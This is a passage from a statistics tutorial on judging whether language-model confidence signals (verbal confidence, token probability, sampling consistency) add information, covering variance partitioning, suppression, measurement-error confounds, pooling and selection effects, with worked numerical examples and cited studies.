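With a correlation of 0.10, the ratio is 0.20. This is below 0.50, so the sign reverses. With the original correlation of 0.35, the ratio is 0.70 and the signals are only redundant. Nickerson and Brown also describe a case in which one predictor is uncorrelated with the outcome. In our example, verbal confidence would then add 0.083 to R², more than six times what it added with a correlation of 0.35. A researcher who first discarded every signal that didn't predict correctness on its own would lose this gain.

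The size of a unique share can therefore mislead. When the correlation of verbal confidence with correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.10, its unique share rose from 0.013 to 0.030. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* includes a similar warning that suppression can inflate the joint model and overstate a predictor's unique variance. The larger share is useful if the aim is only to predict errors. But it is not extra evidence that the model's answers are right, because higher stated confidence predicts more errors in the joint model.

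A signal's correlation with correctness can change sign after controlling for another signal, even when the shared part is positive. If verbal confidence correlated 0.20 with correctness, for example, its partial correlation would be −0.07 and the shared part would be 0.04. Checking for a negative shared part would miss this, so researchers should report the sign of the semi-partial correlation next to the unique share.

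### Three signals and seven regressions

Add sampling consistency (S) to the original example, and suppose it correlates 0.55 with correctness, 0.60 with token probability and 0.40 with verbal confidence. The researcher now runs a regression for each signal alone, for each pair and for all three, which makes seven. The unique share of a signal is the R² of the full regression minus the R² of the regression without it. The other parts come from adding and subtracting the regressions so that no overlap counts twice:

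Shared by T and S only = R²(T,V) + R²(V,S) − R²(V) − R²(T,V,S)

Shared by all three = R²(T) + R²(V) + R²(S) − R²(T,V) − R²(T,S) − R²(V,S) + R²(T,V,S)

The formulas for the other two pairs follow the same pattern. The last column below comes from unrounded values.

| Signals | R² of a regression on these signals | Share that belongs to exactly these signals |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.250 | 0.030 |
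| Verbal confidence | 0.123 | 0.005 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.303 | 0.089 |
| Token probability and verbal confidence | 0.263 | 0.015 |
| Token probability and sampling consistency | 0.348 | 0.111 |
| Verbal confidence and sampling consistency | 0.323 | 0.008 |
| All three | 0.353 | 0.094 |

Adding sampling consistency to the analysis reduces the unique share of token probability from 0.141 to 0.030, even though the token probabilities and the answers are the same, because sampling consistency can also explain the other 0.111. A signal's unique share depends on which other signals are in the analysis, so two studies can report very different unique shares for the same signal without contradicting each other. The partial correlation of verbal confidence also falls, from 0.13 to 0.09, after controlling for both other signals.

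The seven parts must add up to the R² of the full regression, so summing them is an easy way to catch sign errors, which occur even in published work. Nimon, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Erratum*, corrected a plus that should have been a minus in their published formulas for four predictors. In *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how listeners judge emotion in music, the seven printed parts add up to 0.883 but the stated total is 0.833, because the part common to all three predictors is missing its minus sign.

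The number of parts grows quickly, to 15 with four signals and 31 with five. Researchers can reduce it by grouping related measures, such as several summaries of token probability, into one set that enters or leaves the regression together. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, predicted brain activity from 22 sets of features. Calculating every part would have required more than four million regressions, so they used the product measure. In its basic form, this measure needs only one joint regression and multiplies each predictor's standardised weight by its correlation with the target.

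In the two-signal example, the product measure assigns 0.217 to token probability and 0.047 to verbal confidence. These add up to 0.263 only because the measure divides the shared part between the signals. Adding verbal confidence to token probability gains only 0.013, so 0.047 is the wrong figure for deciding whether verbal confidence is worth collecting.

### Yes-or-no targets

Linear regression treats correctness as an ordinary number, and it can predict values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by passing the weighted sum of the signals through the same σ function as a linear probe:

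P(correct) = σ(a + b₁T + b₂V)

The fitting procedure chooses a, b₁ and b₂ to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities that the regression gave to what actually happened:

LL = Σ [zᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here zᵢ is the correctness label, as in the Brier score, and pᵢ is the predicted probability that the answer is right. Values closer to zero are better. McFadden's R² compares the result with a null model that gives every answer the overall accuracy:

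McFadden R² = 1 − LL(model) / LL(null)

If 650 of 1,000 answers are right, the null model has a log-likelihood of −647.4. Suppose a regression on token probability reaches −560, one on verbal confidence reaches −612, and one on both reaches −553. The McFadden values are 0.135, 0.055, and 0.146. The same subtraction as before gives 0.091 unique to token probability, 0.011 unique to verbal confidence, and 0.044 shared. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses seven logistic regressions to apply this method to three signals.

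The smaller regression uses a subset of the larger one's signals, so the two are nested and a likelihood-ratio test can compare them. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, here 2 × (560 − 553) = 14. If verbal confidence added nothing, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 14 is strong evidence that verbal confidence adds something. The test assumes that the rows are independent, and this assumption fails if several rows are rewordings of the same question.

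McFadden's R² measures improvement in log-likelihood, so 0.146 doesn't mean that the signals explain 14.6% of the variance in correctness. For yes-or-no targets like correctness, Stoffel and colleagues use a different R², based on variance on the log-odds scale, which can give a different value for the same data. Researchers who report an R² for such a target should therefore state which one they used.

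The change in AUROC is easier to interpret. The researcher fits the regressions with and without verbal confidence on one part of the data and compares their AUROCs on the rest. If each pair contains one right and one wrong answer, a rise from 0.780 to 0.785 means the larger regression ranks the right answer higher in five more of every 1,000 pairs. With enough questions, a likelihood-ratio test can detect a gain too small to matter in practice.

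Small samples cause the opposite problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* excluded any cell with fewer than 100 complete trials, and every cell it kept had at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per signal. For three signals, that means at least 30 wrong answers, or 30 right answers if those are rarer.

### Rank-based versions

When stated confidence bunches near the top of the scale, a few unusually low values can dominate an ordinary correlation. Rank-based partial correlation reduces their influence by using rank correlations, usually Spearman's, in the same formula. If the three correlations in our example were Spearman correlations, the partial correlation would still be 0.13. *Global target mRNA specification and regulation by the RNA-binding protein ZFP36* uses this method for counts of protein binding sites.

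Using ranks for both signals also prevents the choice between probabilities and their logarithms from affecting the results. Taking logarithms leaves a signal's AUROC unchanged but changes the residuals, because a linear relationship with the probabilities is not linear in their logarithms. The residuals' AUROC can therefore depend on which scale is used. Ranks are the same on both scales, but this method still subtracts only a linear relationship between the ranks.

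### Thousands of activation features

A model's activations at one position may have 5,000 entries, and an ordinary regression with 5,000 weights can usually fit 1,000 answers perfectly. Its R² on those answers would be 1, so the unique share of the activations would be all the variance that token probability left unexplained.

Researchers deal with this in two ways. They limit the weights with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty:

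Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. They also compute R² on answers that played no part in the fitting or in the choice of λ:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Kumaran and colleagues used variance partitioning to measure how much of the variance in a model's stated confidence its activations explain beyond six summaries of token probability. The unique share of the activations is the held-out R² of a regression on both the activations and the summaries, minus the held-out R² of a regression on the summaries alone, calculated on the same answers. R² is 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where yᵢ is the stated confidence for answer i, ŷᵢ is the regression's prediction of it, and ȳ is the average stated confidence.

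If a joint regression uses one penalty, λ, for all features, a λ large enough for 5,000 activation features may also shrink the single weight on token probability, so that the regression underuses a good signal. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists differences in units, number of dimensions and predictive power among the reasons sets of features need different penalties. Banded ridge regression, the method of Dupré la Tour and colleagues, gives each set its own λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) instead chose a new λ for each subset of features, using only the training data. This is simpler, but all features in a joint regression still share one λ.

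Held-out R² can be negative, because a poor regression can predict worse than the average does. It can also fall when features are added, which makes a negative unique share possible. Suppose token probability has a held-out R² of 0.24, the activations have 0.30 and the two together have 0.29. Token probability then has a unique share of −0.01, and the shared part is 0.25, which is more than token probability explains in total. The likely cause is a joint regression that overfits or has the wrong penalty, not suppression.

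Some studies residualise first. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) removes one set of features from both the other set and the brain responses, then predicts one group of residuals from the other. The resulting R², relative to the variance of the residual target, corresponds to a squared partial correlation. Multiplying it by the fraction of the target's variance that remains after residualising gives the unique share. In the two-signal example, this is 0.018 × 0.75, or 0.013.

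Some studies, including *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), estimate explained variance by squaring the correlation between held-out predictions and the target. A squared correlation can't be negative, so predictions that correlate −0.10 with the target would appear to explain 1% of its variance. Checking the sign before squaring avoids this. The 2026 study estimates chance results by shuffling which predictions are paired with which responses 1,000 times and recalculating every part of the variance each time.

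### Bootstrapping the residuals

A partial correlation of 0.13 is an estimate, and another set of questions would give a different one. To imitate new samples, the researcher can bootstrap the table by drawing rows from it at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original. The researcher then repeats the analysis on perhaps 1,000 such tables and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

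The researcher has to repeat the whole analysis, including the regression that produced the residuals, because the slope of 0.50 that linked verbal confidence to token probability is itself an estimate. With 200 answers, its standard error is about 0.06. If the researcher used 0.44 when the true slope was 0.50, some token probability would remain in the residual, and the residual's correlation with correctness would rise from 0.115 to 0.15.

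If the researcher calculates the residuals once and only resamples them, the old slope won't exactly fit each resampled table. The residuals will then correlate slightly with token probability, which adds variation that the real analysis doesn't have. In our example, this would make the interval for the semi-partial correlation about 15% too wide if the spread of the residuals is roughly constant. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* refits the regression in each of 1,000 resamples and then recomputes the AUROC of the residual.

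Bootstrapping the signed semi-partial correlation is better than bootstrapping the unique share. Adding a signal to the regression can't lower R² on the data used for fitting, so even a column of random numbers would have a small positive unique share in nearly every resample, and the interval would exclude zero.

For the bootstrap, the researcher should draw whole questions, with all their versions. If the analysis also uses cross-validation, repeated copies of a question must stay in the same fold. Otherwise the regression could train on one copy and be tested on another.

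### Comparing targets with different base rates

Researchers may want to know whether a signal predicts correctness better or worse than it predicts another target, such as the model's decision to abstain. R² is a bad measure for this when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

Suppose a signal raises a flag on 70% of the cases in which an outcome occurs and on 30% of the cases in which it doesn't. Its AUROC is 0.70 however common the outcome is. The R² values change:

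| How often the outcome occurs | AUROC | R² from linear regression | McFadden R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.119 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.093 |

If half of a model's answers were wrong and it abstained 10% of the time, the linear R² would make the signal look two and a half times as good at predicting errors as at predicting abstention, even though it separates the two groups equally well in both cases. Rank correlations have the same weakness. For a signal with no ties and an AUROC of 0.70, the Spearman correlation is 0.35 when the outcome occurs half the time and 0.21 when it occurs 10% of the time.

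Unique and shared parts have the same problem because they are differences between R² values. Dividing each part by the total R² for the same target shows how the explained variance is split, but not how well the signals predict that target. AUROC and changes in AUROC are safer for comparing targets.

### The procedure

1. Keep the rows that have every signal and the target, and analyse each cell separately.
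2. Calculate all the pairwise correlations, using ranks if the signals are skewed or bunched.
3. Regress the signal of interest on the other signals and save the residual.
4. Correlate the residual with the target to get the semi-partial correlation, and note its sign. For the partial correlation, residualise the target as well.
5. Fit a regression for every combination of signals, using logistic regression for a yes-or-no target. With many features, use ridge regression and held-out data.
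6. Subtract the R² values to get the unique and shared parts, and check that they add up to the total.
7. If a part is negative, look for suppression first. With held-out data, also check for overfitting and a badly chosen penalty.
8. Compare the regressions with and without the signal, using a likelihood-ratio test and the change in held-out AUROC.
9. Bootstrap whole questions and repeat steps 3 to 8 in each resample, except for the likelihood-ratio test.

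## Checking whether a leftover correlation is real

If the regressions show a positive semi-partial correlation for verbal confidence, and its interval excludes zero, the model's report may carry information that its token probabilities lack. But noise, question difficulty, a curved relationship, pooled data or a badly chosen control can also produce the same result.

### Noise in the control variable

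Suppose token probability and verbal confidence are both noisy readings of one hidden quantity, such as how well the model knows the answer. The hidden quantity correlates 0.60 with correctness. Token probability has a repeatability of 0.70, verbal confidence has 0.50, and their errors are independent. Verbal confidence then has nothing of its own to add. The attenuation formula gives the three correlations a researcher would observe:

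r_YT = 0.60 × √0.70 = 0.502

r_YV = 0.60 × √0.50 = 0.424

r_VT = √(0.70 × 0.50) = 0.592

The partial correlation of verbal confidence with correctness is therefore:

(0.424 − 0.502 × 0.592) / √[(1 − 0.252)(1 − 0.350)] = 0.127 / 0.697 = 0.18

The numerator simplifies to 0.424 × (1 − 0.70). Controlling for token probability removes only 70% of the original association, and the remainder would be zero only if token probability were perfectly repeatable. Collecting more questions makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error without reducing the spurious correlation. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.03, so the spurious correlation of 0.18 would look like overwhelming evidence of a real one.

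Adding verbal confidence improves prediction, raising R² from 0.252 to 0.277. But a second token-probability reading, with the same repeatability as the first and an independent error, would raise it to 0.296. The improvement therefore doesn't show that verbal confidence measures something different from token probability.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate this with simulated ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a repeatability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. They also analyse two readings of a single hidden quantity. If that quantity correlates at 0.50 with the outcome and each reading has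 a repeatability of 0.80, both readings will make significant separate contributions in more than 65% of regressions on 300 cases.

The most direct remedy is to measure repeatedly and average the results. Averaging four token-probability readings with independent errors would raise repeatability from 0.70 to 0.90 and lower the spurious partial correlation to 0.07, and averaging ten would lower it to 0.03. If verbal confidence had information of its own, the partial correlation would level off above zero as more readings are averaged. The readings could come from reworded prompts, since rerunning one prompt without random sampling mostly reproduces the same error.

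A researcher with only one reading can correct for an assumed repeatability, R_T, by dividing it out of every term that involves token probability:

corrected r(YV·T) = (r_YV − r_YT × r_VT / R_T) / √[(1 − r_YT² / R_T)(1 − r_VT² / R_T)]

For the correlations above, the answer depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed repeatability of token probability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
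| 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.14 |

The break-even repeatability is the repeatability of token probability at which the partial correlation would disappear, and it equals r_YT × r_VT / r_YV. In the earlier example, with correlations of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.35, the partial correlation of 0.13 would disappear at a repeatability of 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71.

Latent-variable models correct for measurement error within the regression. The researcher specifies a hidden variable behind each signal, estimates the errors from repeated readings, and tests the relationships between the hidden variables. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. For three traits that both questionnaires are supposed to measure, the two versions often appeared to make separate contributions to predicting behaviour in ordinary regressions,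 but almost never did in latent-variable models.

These models need more data. Westfall and Yarkoni found that an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.20 between strongly overlapping measures required about 200 cases when the control was measured perfectly. It required about 400 when the control's repeatability was 0.80 and 2,300 when it was 0.40.

The researcher can also simulate many tables in which both signals measure a single hidden quantity, with noise set to match the measured repeatabilities, and run the planned analysis on each. With 1,000 answers and the values above, about 95% of the partial correlations would fall between 0.12 and 0.24. A partial correlation of 0.30 in the real data would be hard to attribute to noise alone.

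Noise is probably a bigger problem when verbal confidence is the control, as when testing what token probability adds to it. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence in two runs correlated at 0.63. The prompt in the second run included the answers, so this correlation is only a rough guide to repeatability.

Residualising a signal before the regression doesn't help. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does (and what it does not do)*, show that the residualised predictor gets the same weight and standard error as the original would in the joint regression. Only the other predictor's result changes, because its weight now includes the shared part. In the earlier two-signal example, replacing verbal confidence with its residual would leave its weight at 0.13 and raise the weight of token probability from 0.43 to 0.50.

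### Difficulty, topic and length

Even if token probability is perfectly repeatable, it may reflect only part of a question's difficulty. The residual of verbal confidence would then still contain some information about difficulty. This information is useful to a system that only has to decide which questions to pass to a person, but it weakens the claim that the model has evaluated its own answer.

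Controlling for properties of the question can greatly reduce a correlation. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the ratings was between 0.82 and 0.87. After controlling for the entropy of the first token, prompt length and topic, the correlation was 0.10 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.43 for a distilled DeepSeek model.

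Lee and colleagues emphasise that the probe still holds information beyond entropy. Their published correlations imply that controlling for entropy alone would have left a correlation of at least 0.79 in every model, so topic and prompt length explain most of the drop. The probe can still be useful, because some topics are harder than others and controlling for topic removes that part of difficulty too.

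Answer length can also affect both confidence and accuracy. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested a confidence score based on the entropy of the answer's first meaningful token, using three models and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. The score's correlation with answer length was between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tended to be longer and had lower confidence scores, so Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness. On PopQA, the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, they were still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, but fell to −0.05 for Qwen.

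Controlling for correctness tests whether confidence varies with length among equally correct answers. To test whether confidence predicts correctness beyond length, the control has to be length instead. Controlling for length probably wouldn't change the correlation between confidence and correctness much here. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.25, so a linear effect of length could contribute at most 0.25 to that correlation, even if length determined correctness completely.

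Length is more troublesome when it also affects the grading. Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 60% of each group are correct. The grader accepts every correct short answer but wrongly rejects a third of the correct long ones. A signal that only measures shortness has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its AUROC computed from these grades would be 0.60.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found this effect in practice in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They compared eight uncertainty measures under seven ways of grading answers, on four models and four datasets. When grading was based on word overlap or text similarity, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty measures, but it ranked last when language models did the grading. They also proved that grading errors unrelated to a signal only add noise or pull its AUROC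 towards 0.5, while errors related to the signal can systematically favour it.

Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model graders, which agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers, with a human check for each new task. They warn that a grader may share other biases with a signal, especially if the same model produces both the grade and the signal. A writing style that makes an answer look convincing could raise both its grade and the stated confidence.

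The wording of a model's reasoning is another possible common cause. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used regression to find phrases that were associated with high option probabilities. When they told Phi-4 mini to avoid such phrases, its ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 while accuracy barely changed. But telling it to use them also lowered ECE, to 0.132, so the extra instruction may have mattered more than the phrases. If two signals come after the same reasoning text, incidental wording could still shift both.

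### How much confidence is particular to one model

One way to control for difficulty is to use other models. If many models doubt the same questions, one model's doubt may be weak evidence about its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores per question that could explain the correlations between the models' judgements.

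Ordinary correlations would mislead here because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank questions identically, but one answers yes to 50% of them and the other to 90%. Their yes-or-no answers correlate at only 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which treats each answer as a continuous score split at a threshold and would give 1 in this example.

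On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset used here without its passages, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in confidence. The models mostly agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they answered yes. Confidence on mathematics and science coding had no such simple structure, but the method's assumptions also failed there.

The remaining variance could be noise or self-knowledge. To distinguish them, Moran and Whiting checked whether the more confident of two models did better on a question. The average rank correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was only 0.037 on SQuAD. Among pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. On MATH, it came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether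 they could.

Other models' confidence can predict whether a model is right better than the model's own confidence does. On SQuAD, the average judgement of all the models predicted Claude 3 Haiku's correctness with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for 20 samples of Haiku's own judgement. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o (0.751 compared with 0.731), and on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's own judgement did as well as the average.

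*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* is a strong title for this evidence, because the judgements were binary and concerned whether the model could answer a question. Graded confidence in a particular answer might do better. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their confidence, ability and effort from 1 to 10 after answering. These ratings largely kept their predictive value after controls for length and externally rated difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend partly on the model.

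But an external difficulty rating may miss what makes a question hard for language models in general. The accuracy or average confidence of other models on the same question would be a stricter control. If verbal confidence still predicts correctness after controlling for this, it is more likely to reflect something about the particular model being tested.

### Curved relationships and ceilings

Subtracting a straight-line prediction removes only a straight-line relationship. Suppose token probability has three equally spaced and equally common levels, and stated confidence depends on nothing else:

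| Token probability | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Residual of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | −6.7 points |
| Middle | 90% | 80% | +13.3 points |
| High | 90% | 90% | −6.7 points |

All answers at the same level have the same stated confidence, so stated confidence can't help separate right answers from wrong ones within a level. Its semi-partial correlation with correctness is still 0.20, because stated confidence hits a ceiling at 90% and accuracy also levels off, which puts both above their straight-line fits in the middle. Using ranks also gives 0.20, because the two upper levels of stated confidence are tied.

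Plotting the average residual against token probability reveals the problem. The average should be near zero at every level, but here it is low at both ends and high in the middle. Adding the square of token probability to the regression removes this pattern completely. With more levels, a researcher can fit a flexible curve or compare answers within narrow bins of token probability. The flexible curve needs held-out data, because a curve that fits noise creates new errors.

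Very easy and very hard questions can also produce most of a correlation. Moran and Whiting found a correlation of 0.591 between SQuAD questions' positions on the main confidence factor and their positions on the main performance factor. It fell to 0.230 when they kept only questions that 10% to 90% of models answered correctly and 10% to 90% said they could answer. Narrowing the range of difficulty lowers a correlation by itself, so part of the drop is expected. Even so, the full-sample correlation mostly reflects how well confidence separates very easy questions from very hard ones.

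### Pooling models and datasets

Suppose a researcher pools two equally large cells. In the easier cell, 80% of answers are right and stated confidence averages 90. In the harder cell, 40% are right and stated confidence averages 80. Within each cell, stated confidence has a standard deviation of 5 and is unrelated to correctness or token probability. Token probability has the same distribution in both cells. In the pooled data, the semi-partial correlation of stated confidence with correctness is 0.29, because answers in the easier cell have higher stated confidence and are more often right. If the two confidence averages were swapped, the correlation would be −0.29.

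Real models differ in this way. In Moran and Whiting's data, models that said yes often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a median correlation of about 0.5. Pooling models' data can also change which signal looks best. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined data from all their models, the most predictive self-rating changed for two categories of task.

The remedy is to analyse each cell separately, as with the pooled correlations in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues. If the cells are too small, the researcher can subtract each cell's mean from every variable, including correctness, before fitting a joint regression. This assumes that the signals relate to each other in the same way in every cell.

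A result pooled across tasks can be the right one for a different purpose. Bhattacharyya and colleagues mixed tasks deliberately, because the kind of question a general-purpose assistant will get may not be known in advance. Differences between tasks then help to predict errors. But the pooled result depends on the mix of tasks, and it doesn't show that the signal can pick out the wrong answers within any one task.

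### Conditioning on a consequence

Controlling for some variables creates a correlation that wasn't there. Suppose a model has the relevant knowledge for half of its questions, and answers 80% of those correctly and 40% of the rest. Its stated confidence is high for half of the questions in each group. The model later commits to its answer if it has the knowledge, its stated confidence is high, or both.

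Across all questions, stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Among the answers the model commits to, accuracy is 60% when stated confidence is high and 80% when it is low, a correlation of −0.20 between stated confidence and correctness. This happens because the model commits at low confidence only when it can answer the question, but may commit at high confidence even when it can't. Controlling for token probability would remove the correlation only if token probability fully captured whether the model can answer the question.

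The same thing can happen without deliberate selection. A dataset might contain only questions that the model agreed to answer, or only replies from which a program could read a confidence number. In such cases, a correlation appears or changes sign when the researcher selects on the later event or adds it to the regression. Keeping all the questions and leaving that event out of the controls avoids the problem.

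*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* splits the variance in each confidence signal between correctness and the later decision to commit or abstain, holding each constant while measuring the other. The decision comes after the signals, so if verbal confidence influences it, holding the decision constant removes some of the relationship between verbal confidence and correctness. The split reasonably describes how the signals relate to later behaviour, but it can't measure how much verbal confidence predicts correctness on its own. The separate finding that verbal confidence only weakly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones doesn't depend on this control.

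The length analysis by Gabriel and Wang has a related risk, because correctness may depend on both confidence and length. A long answer may be wrong because it had more room for error, while a short wrong answer is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge. Length and confidence could then rise together among wrong answers, which would partly cancel a real negative relationship between them. The near-zero correlations on PopQA may understate how much confidence depends on length.

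Properties of the question, such as its topic and other models' accuracy on it, are safer controls because the model's answer can't affect them. Controlling for anything measured later requires an argument about what causes what.

### The controls a convincing claim needs

To support the claim that verbal confidence adds information to token probability, a study should run these checks on the same questions:

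| Control analysis | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|
| Measure the repeatability of token probability and calculate the break-even value | Repeatability is at or below the break-even value |
| Replace verbal confidence with a second token-probability reading | The second reading improves prediction just as much |
| Within each cell, shuffle verbal confidence among answers with nearly the same token probability | The semi-partial correlation hardly changes |
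| Add topic, answer length and other models' accuracy to the regression | The semi-partial correlation falls to about zero |
| Replace verbal confidence with another model's confidence on the same questions | The other model's confidence predicts equally well |
| Grade the answers in a second way and check a sample by hand | The result depends on the grader |
| Report the semi-partial correlation for every cell | The effect appears only in pooled data |

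For a probe, the second signal should also compete with a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same questions.

The shuffling test takes little computation and detects curved relationships well. In the three-level example, all answers at one level have the same stated confidence, so shuffling leaves the correlation at 0.20. This shows that the correlation didn't come from differences between individual answers. However, shuffling can't detect noise in token probability. In the example with one hidden quantity, the spurious correlation would disappear after shuffling, just as a real one would. Only the repeatability check or a second reading would show that it is spurious.

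## What sampling consistency adds to token probabilities

Sampling consistency takes about ten model calls per question, while token probabilities come with the answer. In the simplest case, where a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no reasoning, the extra calls provide no new information. At temperature 1, the sampler draws each letter with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the share of K samples that choose a letter approaches that probability as K grows. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) includes both measurements, reading the probabilities of two options and counting how often the model picks each option over repeated samples of the same prompt.

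### Sampling noise

With a limited number of samples, the vote share for a letter scatters around p with a standard error of:

√[p(1 − p) / K]

For p = 0.7 and K = 10, the standard error is 0.145, so vote shares of 0.6 and 0.8 are both unremarkable. The earlier estimate that vote share has a repeatability of 0.83 with ten samples assumed an even spread of probabilities between 0 and 1. More generally, if option probability has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ across questions, then:

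R = σ² / (σ² + [μ(1 − μ) − σ²] / K)

With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.25, repeatability is 0.63 for 4 samples, 0.81 for 10 and 0.94 for 40.

Sampling noise makes vote share an imperfect control for option probability. Suppose option probability correlates at 0.50 with correctness. A vote share from ten samples then correlates at 0.45 with correctness and at 0.90 with option probability. Vote share's partial correlation with correctness is zero after controlling for option probability, as it should be, but option probability's is still 0.24 after controlling for vote share. This remainder comes entirely from sampling noise, not from information that sampling misses.

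Vote share also depends on the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. An option with a probability of 0.50 stays at 0.50 if it has a single rival at 0.50, but rises to 0.83 if it has five rivals at 0.10 each. Vote share then depends on how the remaining probability is spread, which the chosen option's probability doesn't show. Using the largest group's share also biases the estimate upward. If two options have a probability of 0.50 each, the larger group in ten samples has an average share of 0.62. Counting matches with the greedy answer avoids this bias.

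### Several wordings for one answer

In free text, a model can express the same answer in many ways. If the researcher counts only exact matches at temperature 1, vote share still estimates the probability of one string, which the token probabilities already give. Grouping answers by meaning changes the quantity:

P(meaning) = Σ P(wording)

Sampling consistency adds an estimate of the total probability of all wordings that share an answer's meaning. Suppose the greedy answers to two questions each have a probability of 0.45. For the first question, other wordings of the same answer have another 0.45. For the second, all the remaining probability belongs to different answers. Token probability is the same for both greedy answers, but as more samples are drawn, vote share approaches 0.90 for the first and 0.45 for the second. In principle, someone could list all the wordings and add up their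 probabilities, but sampling is a practical way to estimate the total.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that counting sampled answers usually underestimates semantic entropy at common sample sizes, because a small sample misses rare meanings. When the answers to a question have three possible meanings, ten samples underestimate entropy by roughly 0.10 nats on average. The bias is worse when there are many possible meanings, since the entropy estimated from ten samples can't exceed 2.30 nats. Corrections reduce the bias, but *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) varies the number of samples, stopping once the estimate is precise enough.

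Sampling also produces the competing answers, which can show why a model is uncertain. Nan and colleagues describe a model that was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The question was ambiguous, so the disagreement didn't mean that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. When Nan and colleagues clarified questions that an auxiliary model had labelled ambiguous, the answers became much more consistent, but clarification had little effect when the auxiliary model had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge.

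### Reasoning before the answer

The two signals differ most when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer a to a question x is then an average over all the chains of reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Vote share estimates P(a | x), the probability of answer a across all the reasoning chains the model could write. The token probability of a final answer is P(a | x, r) for the one chain r that the model sampled. Suppose 60% of chains lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and the model always gives its final answer token a probability of 0.99. The vote share for A is then about 0.60, but the token probability doesn't reflect this split.

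Real chains of reasoning behave much like this. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of its reasoning. Most values were close to either the confidence without reasoning or the confidence after the full chain, and in most chains a single sentence caused the jump from one to the other. On average, this sentence was closer to the middle of the chain than to the end.

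*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares the signals with and without reasoning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with correctness for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Both signals use ten sampled answers, but the first averages their log probabilities without checking whether the answers agree.

| Dataset | Answer probability, without → with reasoning | Agreement, without → with reasoning | Minimum unique share of agreement, with reasoning |
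|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.36 → 0.06 | 0.28 → 0.15 | 0.02 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.40 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.14 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 0.32 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.34 | 0.07 |
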